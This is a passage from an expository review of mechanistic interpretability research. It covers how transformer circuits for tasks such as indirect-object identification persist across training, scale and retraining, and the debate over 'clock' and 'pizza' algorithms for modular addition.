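Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits through the training of Pythia models, each of which has 154 published snapshots spread over 300 billion tokens. The four tasks were IOI, completing a range of years, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and making a verb agree with its subject. For each snapshot of the models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the researchers ranked the connections using edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, then looked for the smallest circuit that achieved at least 80 percent of the model's performance.

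Most models formed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens and name movers between 2 and 8 billion, regardless of size. But individual heads did not keep their functions. In the 160-million-parameter model, a head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The model's main "successor head", which raises the score of the next item in a sequence (such as Friday after Thursday), lost this function near the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 became better at it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed roughly level.

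Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. They identified the IOI circuit in the fully trained 160-million-parameter model, then measured how much of the effect at each of its three stages came from the expected types of head. For the middle stage, they replaced the signals from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers and measured the change in the gap between the two names. They divided this by the change from replacing the signals of all heads that feed the name movers. If another type of head had taken over, the ratio would have fallen. Once the circuit had formed, all three ratios stayed fairly stable in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They were generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the last stage.

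This is good evidence that the broad steps stay the same when different heads carry them out, but weaker evidence about the rest of the computation. With a ratio just above 50 percent, almost half of the effect comes from heads of no known type, and those heads could change without affecting the ratio, as long as their total effect stayed the same. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

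Larger models tended to have larger circuits, with a correlation between model size and number of circuit components of 0.72 for IOI and 0.9 for the year task. In larger circuits, more heads shared the same function, and the extra heads did not seem to be more specialized. A circuit with three name movers and a circuit with ten can therefore both find the names, remove the repeated one and output the remaining one.

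### How the GPT-2 and Pythia circuits differ

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the IOI analysis on GPT-2 medium, which has 384 attention heads compared with 144 in GPT-2 small. They found the same kinds of components and the same basic steps. The main difference is in the heads that lower the score of a name:

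| Stage | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | Pythia, 160 million to 2.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the repeated name | Duplicate token and induction heads | Duplicate token and induction heads | The same, but the smallest model has no duplicate token heads in its circuit |
| Steer the name movers away from it | S-inhibition heads | S-inhibition heads | S-inhibition heads |
| Copy the other name | Name movers | Name movers | Name movers |
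| Lower the score of a name | Two main heads lower the right name, which hurts performance | One head lowers the wrong name, which helps | Copy suppression heads lower the wrong name, which helps |

In GPT-2 medium, the head in the last row attends to the second "John" and makes "John" less likely. It contributes more to the gap between the two names' scores than any other head that directly affects the output, and it takes its input from mostly different heads than the name movers do. The Pythia heads lower the scores of words that appear earlier in the text and that the model is already likely to predict. Both names fit this description, and the heads mainly lower the score of the one that occurs more often. Here too, the S-inhibition heads steer only the name movers.

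GPT-2 small avoids "John" because its name movers attend elsewhere. GPT-2 medium and the Pythia models do this too, but they also lower the score of "John" directly. Whether that counts as a different algorithm depends on the level of detail. "Remove any name that occurs twice" describes all these models, but a description of how they remove it would differ between GPT-2 small and the others. This matters in practice because switching off one of these heads should widen the gap between the names in GPT-2 small and narrow it in the others.

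Merullo and colleagues also compared the IOI task with a second task in GPT-2 medium. In the second task, the prompt mentions a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to give the colour of the pencil. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78 percent) were in both. This is far more overlap than one would expect between two arbitrary tasks, since the circuit for the year task shared only 3 of its 18 components with the IOI circuit.

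But the two tasks use the shared heads in different procedures. In IOI, repetition marks the name to avoid. In the colour task, the repeated word "pencil" marks the object whose colour the model should copy. There, three heads that collect information about the question replace the three S-inhibition heads, and the head that lowers the wrong name's score hardly contributes. Two circuits can therefore overlap heavily even when one of their steps works in opposite ways.

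GPT-2 medium named the right colour only 49.6 percent of the time, although its answer was always one of the three colours. Merullo and colleagues then forced the S-inhibition heads and the head that lowers names to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7 percent, and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit. This shows that the connection between these heads also works outside IOI, but it is not a practical way to improve the model, because the researchers had to specify which colours were wrong.

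The overlap was smaller in larger GPT-2 models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the greatest direct effect on each task and found that the two tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Even so, five of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL acted the same way on both tasks, four as movers and one as a negative mover.

### Which heads return after retraining

These models differ in size, and the GPT-2 and Pythia families also differ in training data. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained each of 26 transformer designs repeatedly, changing only the random starting weights between runs. The designs had 2 to 12 layers. They trained each of the 24 smaller designs 50 times, and each of the two designs the size of GPT-2 small 5 times.

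The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 3 in one run may correspond to head 7 in another. Bali and colleagues therefore matched heads by their attention patterns on 100 prompts. The stability of a head h is

S(h) = average over other runs of [ max over heads h′ in the same layer of sim(h, h′) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity between the two heads' attention weights, averaged over the prompts. It equals 1 if the heads always distribute their attention identically.

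In a design with eight layers of eight heads, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in the fifth, and rose again towards the last layer. Other designs followed a similar pattern, with a larger dip in deeper networks and on longer prompts. Allowing heads to match heads in any layer raised the scores only slightly. Most heads still matched heads at a similar depth, though middle-layer heads more often matched heads in neighbouring layers.

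The measure may exaggerate the dip. Bali and colleagues found that heads within an early or late layer resemble one another more than heads within a middle layer do. When a layer's heads are all alike, almost any of them will have a good match in another run. Attention patterns also show only where a head takes information from, so two heads with the same pattern may move different information.

Unstable heads may still be important. Removing them tended to harm the model's predictions more in deeper layers than in early ones, although the correlations were small and noisy. Training with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer that handles weight decay separately, made heads more stable in the deeper networks and had almost no effect on how well those networks predicted text. Two laboratories could therefore train models that perform about equally well but differ in how reliably their heads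 recur.

The residual stream was more stable than the heads, according to a similarity measure that ignores rotations. This fits Schiffman's finding that separately trained networks can hold the same information along different directions. Later layers may therefore receive the same information across networks even when different heads produce it.

This is a problem for circuits identified by their specific heads. The S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 medium are in layers 12 and 13 of 24, and most of its name movers are in the next few layers. In the 8- and 12-layer designs, the least stable layer was about 40 to 80 percent of the way through the network, a range that includes these layers. Bali and colleagues did not study GPT-2 medium or any particular circuit, so their results don't show that its IOI heads would fail to recur. But the results are a reason not to expect a retrained model to have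 an S-inhibition head at the same layer and head index. The function is more likely to recur, since the Pythia models of different sizes all had S-inhibition heads and name movers.

### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the model and the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each sequence starts with five words, followed by a target word and ten distractors, and then repeats the first five words. The model has to predict the target, which the induction algorithm can do whether the words are common or rare.

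Pythia's training data is public, so the researchers could count how often each word occurs in it. They created four frequency bands of lowercase words matched in length, plus a control condition that sampled words in proportion to their frequency. For each of five models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they generated three separate sets of sequences per condition and ran ACDC on each set, which gave 75 circuits.

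They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of edges in both by the number in at least one. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 for two circuits from the same band and 0.366 for circuits from different bands. The difference was small but statistically reliable in all five models. In all but the smallest model, the circuits for rarer words were also larger. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1 percent accuracy on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands reached only 71.7 percent on the rarer ones. From these results alone, one might conclude that the model has a special mechanism for copying rare words.

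To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues separated the edges that ACDC had selected in all five conditions, the universal core, from those it had selected in only one. They added one condition's own edges to the core and measured how much accuracy improved in each condition. The result is a ratio:

transfer efficiency = average gain in the other conditions / gain in the edges' own condition

A transfer efficiency near 1 means the edges help as much in the other conditions as in their own, and a value near 0 means they help only in their own. In the largest model, the gain was 0.756 in the edges' own condition and 0.733 in the others, an efficiency of 97 percent. The lowest efficiency was 81 percent, in the smallest model, which was bad at the task to begin with. Random sets of edges of the same size raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.03.

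The edges specific to one condition had zero accuracy by themselves. At most 2 percent of them appeared in all three extractions for their condition, compared with 57 to 82 percent of the edges in the universal core. The core contained most of the copying mechanism. In the largest model, it included all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head.

The universal core alone, however, achieved only 71 percent of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and 14 percent in the largest. Adding the edges that ACDC selected in three or four of the five conditions closed at least 99 percent of the remaining gap in every model with more than 70 million parameters. Bayat Makou and colleagues use the term "phantom specialization" for such differences in structure without a corresponding difference in function.

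ACDC's pruning can easily produce different circuits even when the model does the same thing. When two heads supply the same information, ACDC can remove the one it tests first, but it then has to keep the other. Slightly different inputs could push the first head's effect above the threshold, and ACDC would then keep that head and remove the other.

This also happens within a single frequency band. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 percent of the edges appeared in all three extractions from the same band, but the circuits were about equally accurate on each other's test data. The low overlap may come from noise in the extraction, several equally good minimal circuits, or several independent routes in the model itself. Bayat Makou and colleagues consider the first two explanations well supported. To establish the third, they would have to selectively remove several circuits from the model.

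They also ran interchange interventions between sequences from different bands, at the last position of the text. In the four larger models, IIA was at least 94 percent, almost the same as for two sequences from one band. However, these figures are for the layer where the intervention worked best, which was the last or nearly the last. The activations may already contain the answer by then, so the result shows that the models represent answers in a common form, but is weaker evidence about how the models find them.

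The model does seem to settle on its final prediction later for rare words than for common ones, 78 to 90 percent of the way through the layers compared with 61 to 72 percent. Pîslar and colleagues could not tell whether a model used several methods or finished a single method at different layers, and the copying task appears to be an example of the latter.

### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

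The result also depends on what researchers count as part of a circuit. Suppose a head A sends information to B, C and D, and ACDC keeps only the edge from A to B. In edge-level evaluation, B receives A's normal output, while C and D receive the corrupted version. In source-level evaluation, all three receive A's normal output because A is the source of at least one edge in the circuit, so the test also includes the edges to C and D, which ACDC removed.

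The largest model's universal core had an accuracy of about 12 percent at edge level and 97 percent at source level, a gap of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the gap was 22 points. A researcher using only the source-level test would think the largest model's core was almost complete, and would not notice how much depends on edges that vary between extractions.

Source-level evaluation is a reasonable way to check whether the right components are in the circuit, but it cannot support a claim about how they are connected. Most circuit studies work at this coarser level, according to Bayat Makou and colleagues. For instance, the 78 percent overlap between the IOI and colour tasks is measured in heads, and the connections between those heads could overlap much less.

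### Can the tests detect two real mechanisms?

Finding no functional difference is weak evidence that none exists if the method would have missed one. To check whether their method could detect a difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determines which rule applies. Under one rule, the model must find an earlier occurrence of the query token and copy the token after it. Under the other, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a fixed table it memorized during training.

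Seven of the ten models learned both rules. Before looking for circuits, the researchers removed either the attention heads or the MLP blocks from all layers after the first. In six models, removing the heads impaired copying but not the memorized table, and removing the MLP blocks did the reverse. They ran the full procedure on these six:

| Comparison | Two circuits for the same rule | Circuits for different rules |
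|---|---|---|
| Overlap of edges | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Transfer | 99.9% of accuracy on the circuit's own data | Transfer efficiency of −6% |

Circuits of these sizes would overlap by about 0.14 by chance. The transfer efficiency was negative, so edges specific to one rule gave no benefit under the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are as distinct as these.

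The researchers also repeated the main experiment on subject–verb agreement, where the model had to choose "is" or "are" when a noun closer to the verb differed in number from the subject. Transfer efficiency was 94 to 99 percent, and the edges selected in at least three of five conditions again recovered nearly all of the accuracy. But the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models, transfer was better from common to rare words than from rare to common. The pattern in the copying task therefore does not reflect a general rule about rare words.

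### How far the negative result goes

The copying task always requires the same computation, so it is a good way to show that different circuits can implement the same algorithm, but not to measure how often they do. The study also covers only one family of models and two tasks.

ACDC keeps or removes each edge for all positions in the text at once. If the model used the same edge at different positions for rare and common words, the circuits would look alike. ACDC would also miss differences between features inside a component. The transfer test could reliably detect an advantage for a circuit's own band only if it was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

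Edges specific to one band did have a small advantage, raising accuracy by 1.6 to 2.9 points more in that band than in the others. This advantage disappeared when Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the missing activations with zeros instead of values from corrupted inputs, and they take this as a sign that the corrupted inputs had caused it. But using zeros reduced the larger models' accuracy to almost nothing, so any advantage would have been hard to detect. When they used averages, the advantage was not statistically significant, though it was about 7 points in two of the models. A second extraction method, which selected largely different edges, found differences of at most 4.6 points, some of which favored the other bands. A completely separate mechanism for rare words therefore seems very unlikely, but a slight specialization is still possible.

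### What a claim of two mechanisms requires

A researcher who finds different circuits for two conditions should first measure how much circuits for the same condition differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting the circuit at least three times, and five times for models with a billion parameters or more. The comparison should also stay within one model. In their data, the correlation between a circuit's relative size and its share of universal edges was 0.96 when they pooled all the models, but averaged 0.01 within individual models.

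The next test is whether each circuit's edges also work on the other circuit's inputs. If the circuits are separate mechanisms, each should do clearly better on its own inputs, and the edges found only in that circuit should help on those inputs but add little on others. This should hold regardless of which values replace the missing activations. The last test is to remove from the full model the components thought to be specific to one mechanism. This should hurt performance in the condition that uses that mechanism but not in the other, as in the task with two rules.

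Two different circuits may still run the same algorithm. A model could have one pair of heads for copying English words and another for copying Chinese words. The circuits would barely overlap and would not transfer, and removing either pair would affect only one language. But both pairs could run the induction algorithm.

Two computations that use the same head also aren't necessarily the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues point to another group's analysis of IOI, in which the same name mover head carries different signals for different sentence templates.

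To show that two algorithms differ, a researcher has to state both and find an intermediate variable whose value differs between them. For example, Wang and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 small avoids the repeated name or its position. Both methods give the same answer to an ordinary IOI sentence, so only an intervention could distinguish them.

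## Do networks learn one algorithm or several for modular addition?

Modular addition is a task small enough to work through by hand, and researchers have written out two algorithms for it. They still disagree about whether trained networks use both.

Modular addition means adding two numbers a and b and keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number p. On a clock, where p is 12, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock because 13 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 1. The networks receive each number as an arbitrary symbol, so they have to learn from examples how the numbers are related.

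### The clock algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a one-layer transformer trained with p = 113. They concluded that it places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. Other researchers later named this the clock algorithm. It uses an angle w = 2πk/p, where the whole number k is called the frequency, and has three steps:

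1. Turn a into the point (cos wa, sin wa) and b into the point (cos wb, sin wb).
2. Multiply and combine these values to get the point for the sum:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb
3. Give every possible answer c the score
   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) · cos wc + sin(w(a+b)) · sin wc

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of p. Taking the remainder requires no separate step, because angles repeat after a full turn.

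For 10 + 3 on a clock face with k = 1, w is 30 degrees. The number 10 is at 300 degrees, which is the point (0.5, −0.866), and 3 is at 90 degrees, which is (0, 1). Step 2 gives a cosine of 0.5 · 0 − (−0.866) · 1 = 0.866 and a sine of −0.866 · 0 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.5. The point (0.866, 0.5) is at 30 degrees, the position of 1. In step 3, the correct answer, 1, gets a score of 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 get 0.866, and 7, on the opposite side, gets −1.

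With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours are so close that the second-best answer would score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's 1. The network therefore adds the scores from several circles with different frequencies. The network Nanda and colleagues studied used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the number next to it scores about −2.

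Several measurements support this account. Five terms of the form cos(w(a+b−c)), one per frequency, explain 95 percent of the variance in the network's output scores. Directions in the MLP activations also match cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), with 93 to 98 percent of variance explained. Keeping only the five frequencies in the output reduced the network's loss (its average error) by 70 percent. Removing the ten directions for these sines and cosines from the MLP activations made the network perform worse than random guessing.

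These tests provide little evidence about step 2. Nanda and colleagues showed that the products appear in the MLP activations, but not how the attention heads and the MLP block produce them together. The dispute about a second algorithm is mostly about how they do this.

### Grokking

The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but nearly all other pairs wrong. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on the other pairs rose abruptly to almost 100 percent, a delayed jump called grokking.

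Because Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, they could go back and check how much of the algorithm was present at each point in training. They measured the loss with only the key frequencies kept, and the loss on the training pairs with only those frequencies removed. Training fell into three phases:

- Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorized its examples and made no use of the key frequencies.
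- From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, it built up the clock algorithm. Removing the key frequencies hurt more and more, although its accuracy on new pairs hardly changed.
- From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, it lost the memorized solution, and its accuracy on new pairs jumped.

They attribute the last change to weight decay, a penalty on large weights, because the clock algorithm needs smaller weights than memorizing the answers does. Their networks did not grok without a penalty of this kind.

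From behaviour alone, researchers would therefore have dated the algorithm's appearance several thousand epochs too late. They would also have missed a long period in which the network contained two methods, a memorized table and a general procedure. The measures cannot predict grokking, though. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers usually derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier snapshots.

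*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a somewhat different timeline for a simpler network without attention, trained with p = 23. In this account, the frequencies inside each neuron compete from the start, and the one with the best random starting values becomes dominant. Memorization is an early, noisy version of the final solution, and weight decay later removes the other frequencies. The weights also kept growing after memorization, whereas in the transformer they shrank.

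### The pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer that could not use attention to multiply. Normally, a head's attention weights depend on the input and multiply the information the head moves, which is one way to get the products in step 2. The researchers fixed the weights so that every position always got the same share. The MLP block then received, in effect, only the sum of the two embeddings, but the network still learned the task perfectly, with p = 59.

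Its embeddings also formed circles. But a network that can only add the two points gets their midpoint (up to a constant factor), which lies inside the circle:

midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The midpoint lies on the line through the centre at angle w(a + b)/2, at a distance of |cos(w(a−b)/2)| from the centre. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on the same line. The areas closest to each line look like slices of a pizza, which gives the algorithm its name.

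To find the answer, the network has to double the angle. It can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. ReLU makes absolute values easy to compute, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The score for each answer c is then about

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

This is the clock's score multiplied by the length of the midpoint.

For 10 + 3 on the clock face, the midpoint of (0.5, −0.866) and (0, 1) is (0.25, 0.067). Its length is 0.26 and its direction is 15 degrees, half of the 30 degrees we want. The difference of the absolute values, 0.25 − 0.067 = 0.183, stands in for the cosine. The same calculation on axes turned by 45 degrees, |0.25 + 0.067|/√2 − |0.25 − 0.067|/√2 = 0.095, stands in for the sine. The point (0.183, 0.095) is at 27 degrees, and the nearest number on the clock is 1.

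Trained networks use many more neurons for this step. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that the MLP block approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

The integral runs over a full turn of φ. Each neuron has its own φ and contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve. Its output weights have twice the phase of its input weights, as the formula requires, and the neurons' phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle. The same pattern held in another 150 transformers.

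### Where the pizza fails

The method fails when a and b are directly opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8. The sums are 8 and 10, but no computation that uses only the midpoint could tell them apart. With k = 1, this happens when a − b is half of p. If p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the midpoint can still be so close to the centre that the signal almost disappears.

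Other frequencies arrange the numbers in a different order, so a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another. The main circles in Zhong and colleagues' network had frequencies k = 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers 26 apart, the midpoint is only 0.03 from the center of the first circle, but 0.53 from the center of the second and 0.34 from the center of the third.

When the researchers kept only one circle of the embeddings, the network's accuracy was 32.8 percent overall and zero for particular values of a − b. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4 percent, while the network with ordinary attention got every pair right.

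The constant-attention network also had an extra circle for each main one, arranged so that nearly opposite pairs became close neighbours. Zhong and colleagues thought that these extra circles mattered early in training and very little by the end. Yip and colleagues give them a larger role. They noticed that the output of supposed pizza networks was closer to the clock formula than to the pizza formula, and they attribute this to secondary frequencies that compensate for the failures. So the same network can look like a pizza when researchers isolate one circle and more like a clock when they look at the whole output.

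### Telling the two apart

Both algorithms give the right answer, so Zhong and colleagues needed measures other than accuracy to distinguish them. The first, gradient symmetricity, compares how the score for an answer responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b, and averages the similarity between the two responses. The clock algorithm multiplies the embeddings, so the effect of changing one depends on the other, and the two responses generally differ. The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the two responses are identical.

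The second measure, distance irrelevance, tests whether the score of the correct answer depends on a − b, as it should for the pizza algorithm. It is the typical spread of these scores among input pairs with the same difference, divided by the spread among all pairs, so it is low when the difference explains most of the variation.

| | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate value | A point on the circle at the angle of a + b | The midpoint of a and b |
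| Operation needed | Multiplication | Absolute value |
| Does confidence depend on a − b? | No | Yes |
| Network measured | Ordinary attention | Constant attention |
| Gradient symmetricity | 33.36% | 99.37% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |

On each of the three main circles of the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained more than 99 percent of the variance in the output scores, while the clock formula explained about 75 percent.

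Zhong and colleagues then trained many transformers between these two extremes, mixing constant and learned attention in proportions set by an "attention rate" from 0 (all constant) to 1 (all learned). In one-layer networks of a fixed width, low rates mostly produced pizzas and high rates mostly clocks, with a fairly sharp change in between. In wider networks, the change came at a higher rate. They suggest that extra width improves the linear layers more than it improves attention, which still assigns only a single number to each position.

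The boundary is not absolute. After several attempts at training, a very wide transformer with fully ordinary attention learned the pizza algorithm, and a network that ended up using the clock algorithm showed a pizza-like pattern early in training. Some networks may also be hybrids that use different algorithms on different circles.

Only 34 percent of the successful one-layer transformers had embeddings that passed the researchers' strict test for circles, and with two to four layers the share was 6 to 12 percent. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or in three-dimensional curves, and the researchers did not work out how those networks add. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls a circular arrangement a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. That description can fit these results if many of the networks that failed the test have nearly circular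 embeddings, but the argument about clocks and pizzas covers only the networks that passed.

### The case for one algorithm

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks, pizzas and networks without attention all follow one template, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

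The exact theorem concerns a modulus that splits into factors with no common divisor other than 1, such as 12 = 3 · 4. We can find 10 + 3 modulo 12 from its remainders after division by 3 and by 4, which are both 1. The first remainder leaves the candidates 1, 4, 7 and 10, and the second leaves 1, 5 and 9, so the answer is 1, the only number in both lists. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that all have the same remainder.

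Two circles can together identify the correct answer. With p = 12, k = 4 and w = 2πk/p, the score cos(w(13−c)) repeats every three numbers, so it is 1 only for the candidates 1, 4, 7 and 10. With k = 3, it repeats every four numbers and is 1 only for 1, 5 and 9. The two scores add up to 2 for the correct answer, c = 1, and to at most 1 for every other candidate.

A prime number such as 59 or 113 has no factors other than 1 and itself, so McCracken and colleagues define approximate cosets, which they illustrate by comparing p = 66 with p = 67. Suppose a neuron computes cos(2π · 11a/p). For p = 66, its value is 1 at 0, 6, 12, 18 and every other multiple of 6. For p = 67, its values at 0, 6, 12 and 18 are 1, 0.996, 0.982 and 0.961, which are similar but no longer identical, while its value at 1 is only 0.51. The numbers that can be reached from 0 in a few steps of 6 form an approximate coset.

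In this template, the network uses a handful of frequencies. For each one, neurons pick out approximate cosets that contain a + b. The network adds up the results, and the answer is the number that belongs to all of these cosets.

This account makes predictions that the clock and pizza descriptions do not make by themselves. One is that the number of frequencies should grow only with the logarithm of p. If a network draws m frequencies at random, the right answer beats every other by more than δm, with a probability of at least ρ, whenever

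m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For p = 113, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, four frequencies are enough, and a modulus ten times larger needs only six. In trained networks, the number of frequencies did grow logarithmically with p. McCracken and colleagues also found that with p = 66, all the designs they tried preferred frequencies that give exact cosets.

Two things weaken this argument against separate algorithms. First, the formula assumes that the scores are sums of cos(w(a+b−c)), which leaves out the factor that distinguishes the pizza algorithm. Second, the definition of an approximate coset is very broad. Any neuron whose input is a cosine is active on one stretch of the circle, and that stretch counts as an approximate coset. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that every sinusoidal function satisfies their theorem, so they work mainly on showing that neurons are sinusoidal.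 In nearly all their networks, first-layer neurons fit the form cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂), with separate phases φ₁ and φ₂ for the two inputs.

*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) proves that training a network with one neuron need not produce a single frequency. There is a better reason to expect sines and cosines in ordinary networks. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) traces them to the training data, whose statistics for modular addition are cyclic shifts. Frequencies are the natural coordinates for such shifts, so training affects each frequency almost independently.

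### Comparing the shapes

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that networks with learned attention do not run the clock algorithm.

They grouped the neurons by frequency and looked at the shape that each group's activations form just before the ReLU, over all pairs of inputs. If every neuron is a sum of two cosines, only two shapes are possible. When each neuron has the same phase for a and for b, the points fill a disc, whose coordinates are those of the pizza's midpoint. When the two phases are independent, the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps the angles of a and b separate. A clock would give a third shape, a circle on which all pairs with the same sum share one point.

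The groups they examined in Zhong and colleagues' published networks, one labelled a pizza and the other a clock, both gave a disc. Two dimensions captured more than 99 percent of the variation in each case, and in both networks the neurons were most active when a was close to b. A torus appeared only in networks that concatenate the two embeddings instead of adding them.

To check this on a larger scale, the researchers trained 703 networks of each design and compared where the neurons were most active. On a measure of the distance between distributions, where 0 means no difference, constant and learned attention were 0.03 apart, while each was 0.17 to 0.20 from the side-by-side design.

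For deeper networks they used Betti numbers, which count the pieces, loops and enclosed hollows in a shape. A disc has the numbers (1, 0, 0), a circle (1, 1, 0) and a torus (1, 2, 1). With either kind of attention, the first layer was usually a disc, and later layers were discs or circles. Some of the discs in later layers are probably misidentified circles, because the method often misses a small hole.

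The measurements are evidence against the clean clock. They show that the theorem's assumption roughly holds and that the "clock" network had a disc where a clean clock would have a circle. The theorem alone is not evidence, because its assumption already rules out the clock. A sum of one function of a and one function of b cannot be a function of a + b alone.

But the two kinds of network differ in some respects. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also recalculated Zhong and colleagues' measures, using every possible combination of inputs and outputs. Neither measure completely separated the individual networks by kind. The difference between constant and learned attention was moderate on distance irrelevance, at 0.21, but 0.78 on gradient symmetricity, which they label very strong in their table. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the two are very close under all metrics.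 They also report that with learned attention, some first-layer neurons contain an additional term that depends on the sum of a and b, and they describe attention as a weak non-linearity. Such networks seem to use mostly the pizza algorithm, with a little multiplication.

### Discovery or choice of level?

Part of the disagreement is factual, since researchers can measure whether an ordinary transformer has a circle or a disc after its attention layer. The discs count against the original clock account, as does the gap in that account's second step. Nanda and colleagues' measurements establish that the network uses circles and that its scores roughly follow cos(w(a+b−c)), but a network using the pizza algorithm with enough frequencies would pass most of the same tests.

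The rest of the disagreement depends on how much detail an algorithm should include. McCracken and colleagues compare their template to breadth-first search, a method for exploring a network of points, which a programmer can write with a queue or a linked list. By this comparison, clock and pizza are two implementations of one algorithm. In an appendix, though, they place the shared solution at Marr's computational level, which describes what a system computes rather than how. At that level it does not conflict with Zhong and colleagues, who never denied that clocks and pizzas compute the same thing.

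Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues similarly propose that all these networks break down the same map from a torus to a circle, which takes the angles of a and b to the angle of a + b. Any network that adds correctly using circles must compute this map, so sharing it does not show that two networks take the same steps. If an algorithm is a sequence of steps over intermediate variables, it matters how a network breaks the map down. A midpoint discards information that two separate angles preserve, as the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) show.

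Some variation clearly belongs to the implementation. He et al. trained a network with ReLU and then replaced the ReLU with other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent with |x|, x² or x⁴, but fell to about 4 percent with x or x³. So the network needs a function that treats positive and negative inputs alike, or has a part that does, but the exact function hardly matters. The network adds its inputs before applying this function, so it belongs with the pizza networks, and its dependence on a − b remains after the swap.

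That dependence has consequences that "approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem" would not lead anyone to expect. With x² as the function, the length factor is squared, and the main part of the score can be rewritten as

cos²(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b−c)) = ½ cos(w(a+b−c)) + ¼ cos(w(2a−c)) + ¼ cos(w(2b−c))

The last two terms favour the wrong answers 2a and 2b. For 10 + 3 with p = 23, the correct answer is 13, and the strongest wrong answers should be 20 and 6. He et al. prove that in an idealized network with all frequencies equally represented, the peaks at these two wrong answers are half as high as the peak at the correct one. The clock formula has no such peaks. Predicting where a network is likely to make mistakes therefore requires the more detailed description, but the template is enough to predict how many frequencies a new network will use.

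Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) still use the more detailed distinction, citing clock and pizza as two mechanistically different solutions in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*. Others have proposed that large language models add using a clock algorithm. Schiffman looks for cyclic structure in trained networks without first choosing between such algorithms.

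An interchange intervention could distinguish the two descriptions directly. On a clock face, 10 + 3 and 0 + 1 both equal 1. In a clock network, copying the intermediate value from the 0 + 1 run into the 10 + 3 run should change nothing. In a pizza network, it should increase the length of the midpoint from 0.26 to 0.97 and make the network much more confident. Both networks would still answer 1, so interchange intervention accuracy would not detect the difference, and the researcher would have to compare the output scores.

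## How do language models add ordinary numbers?

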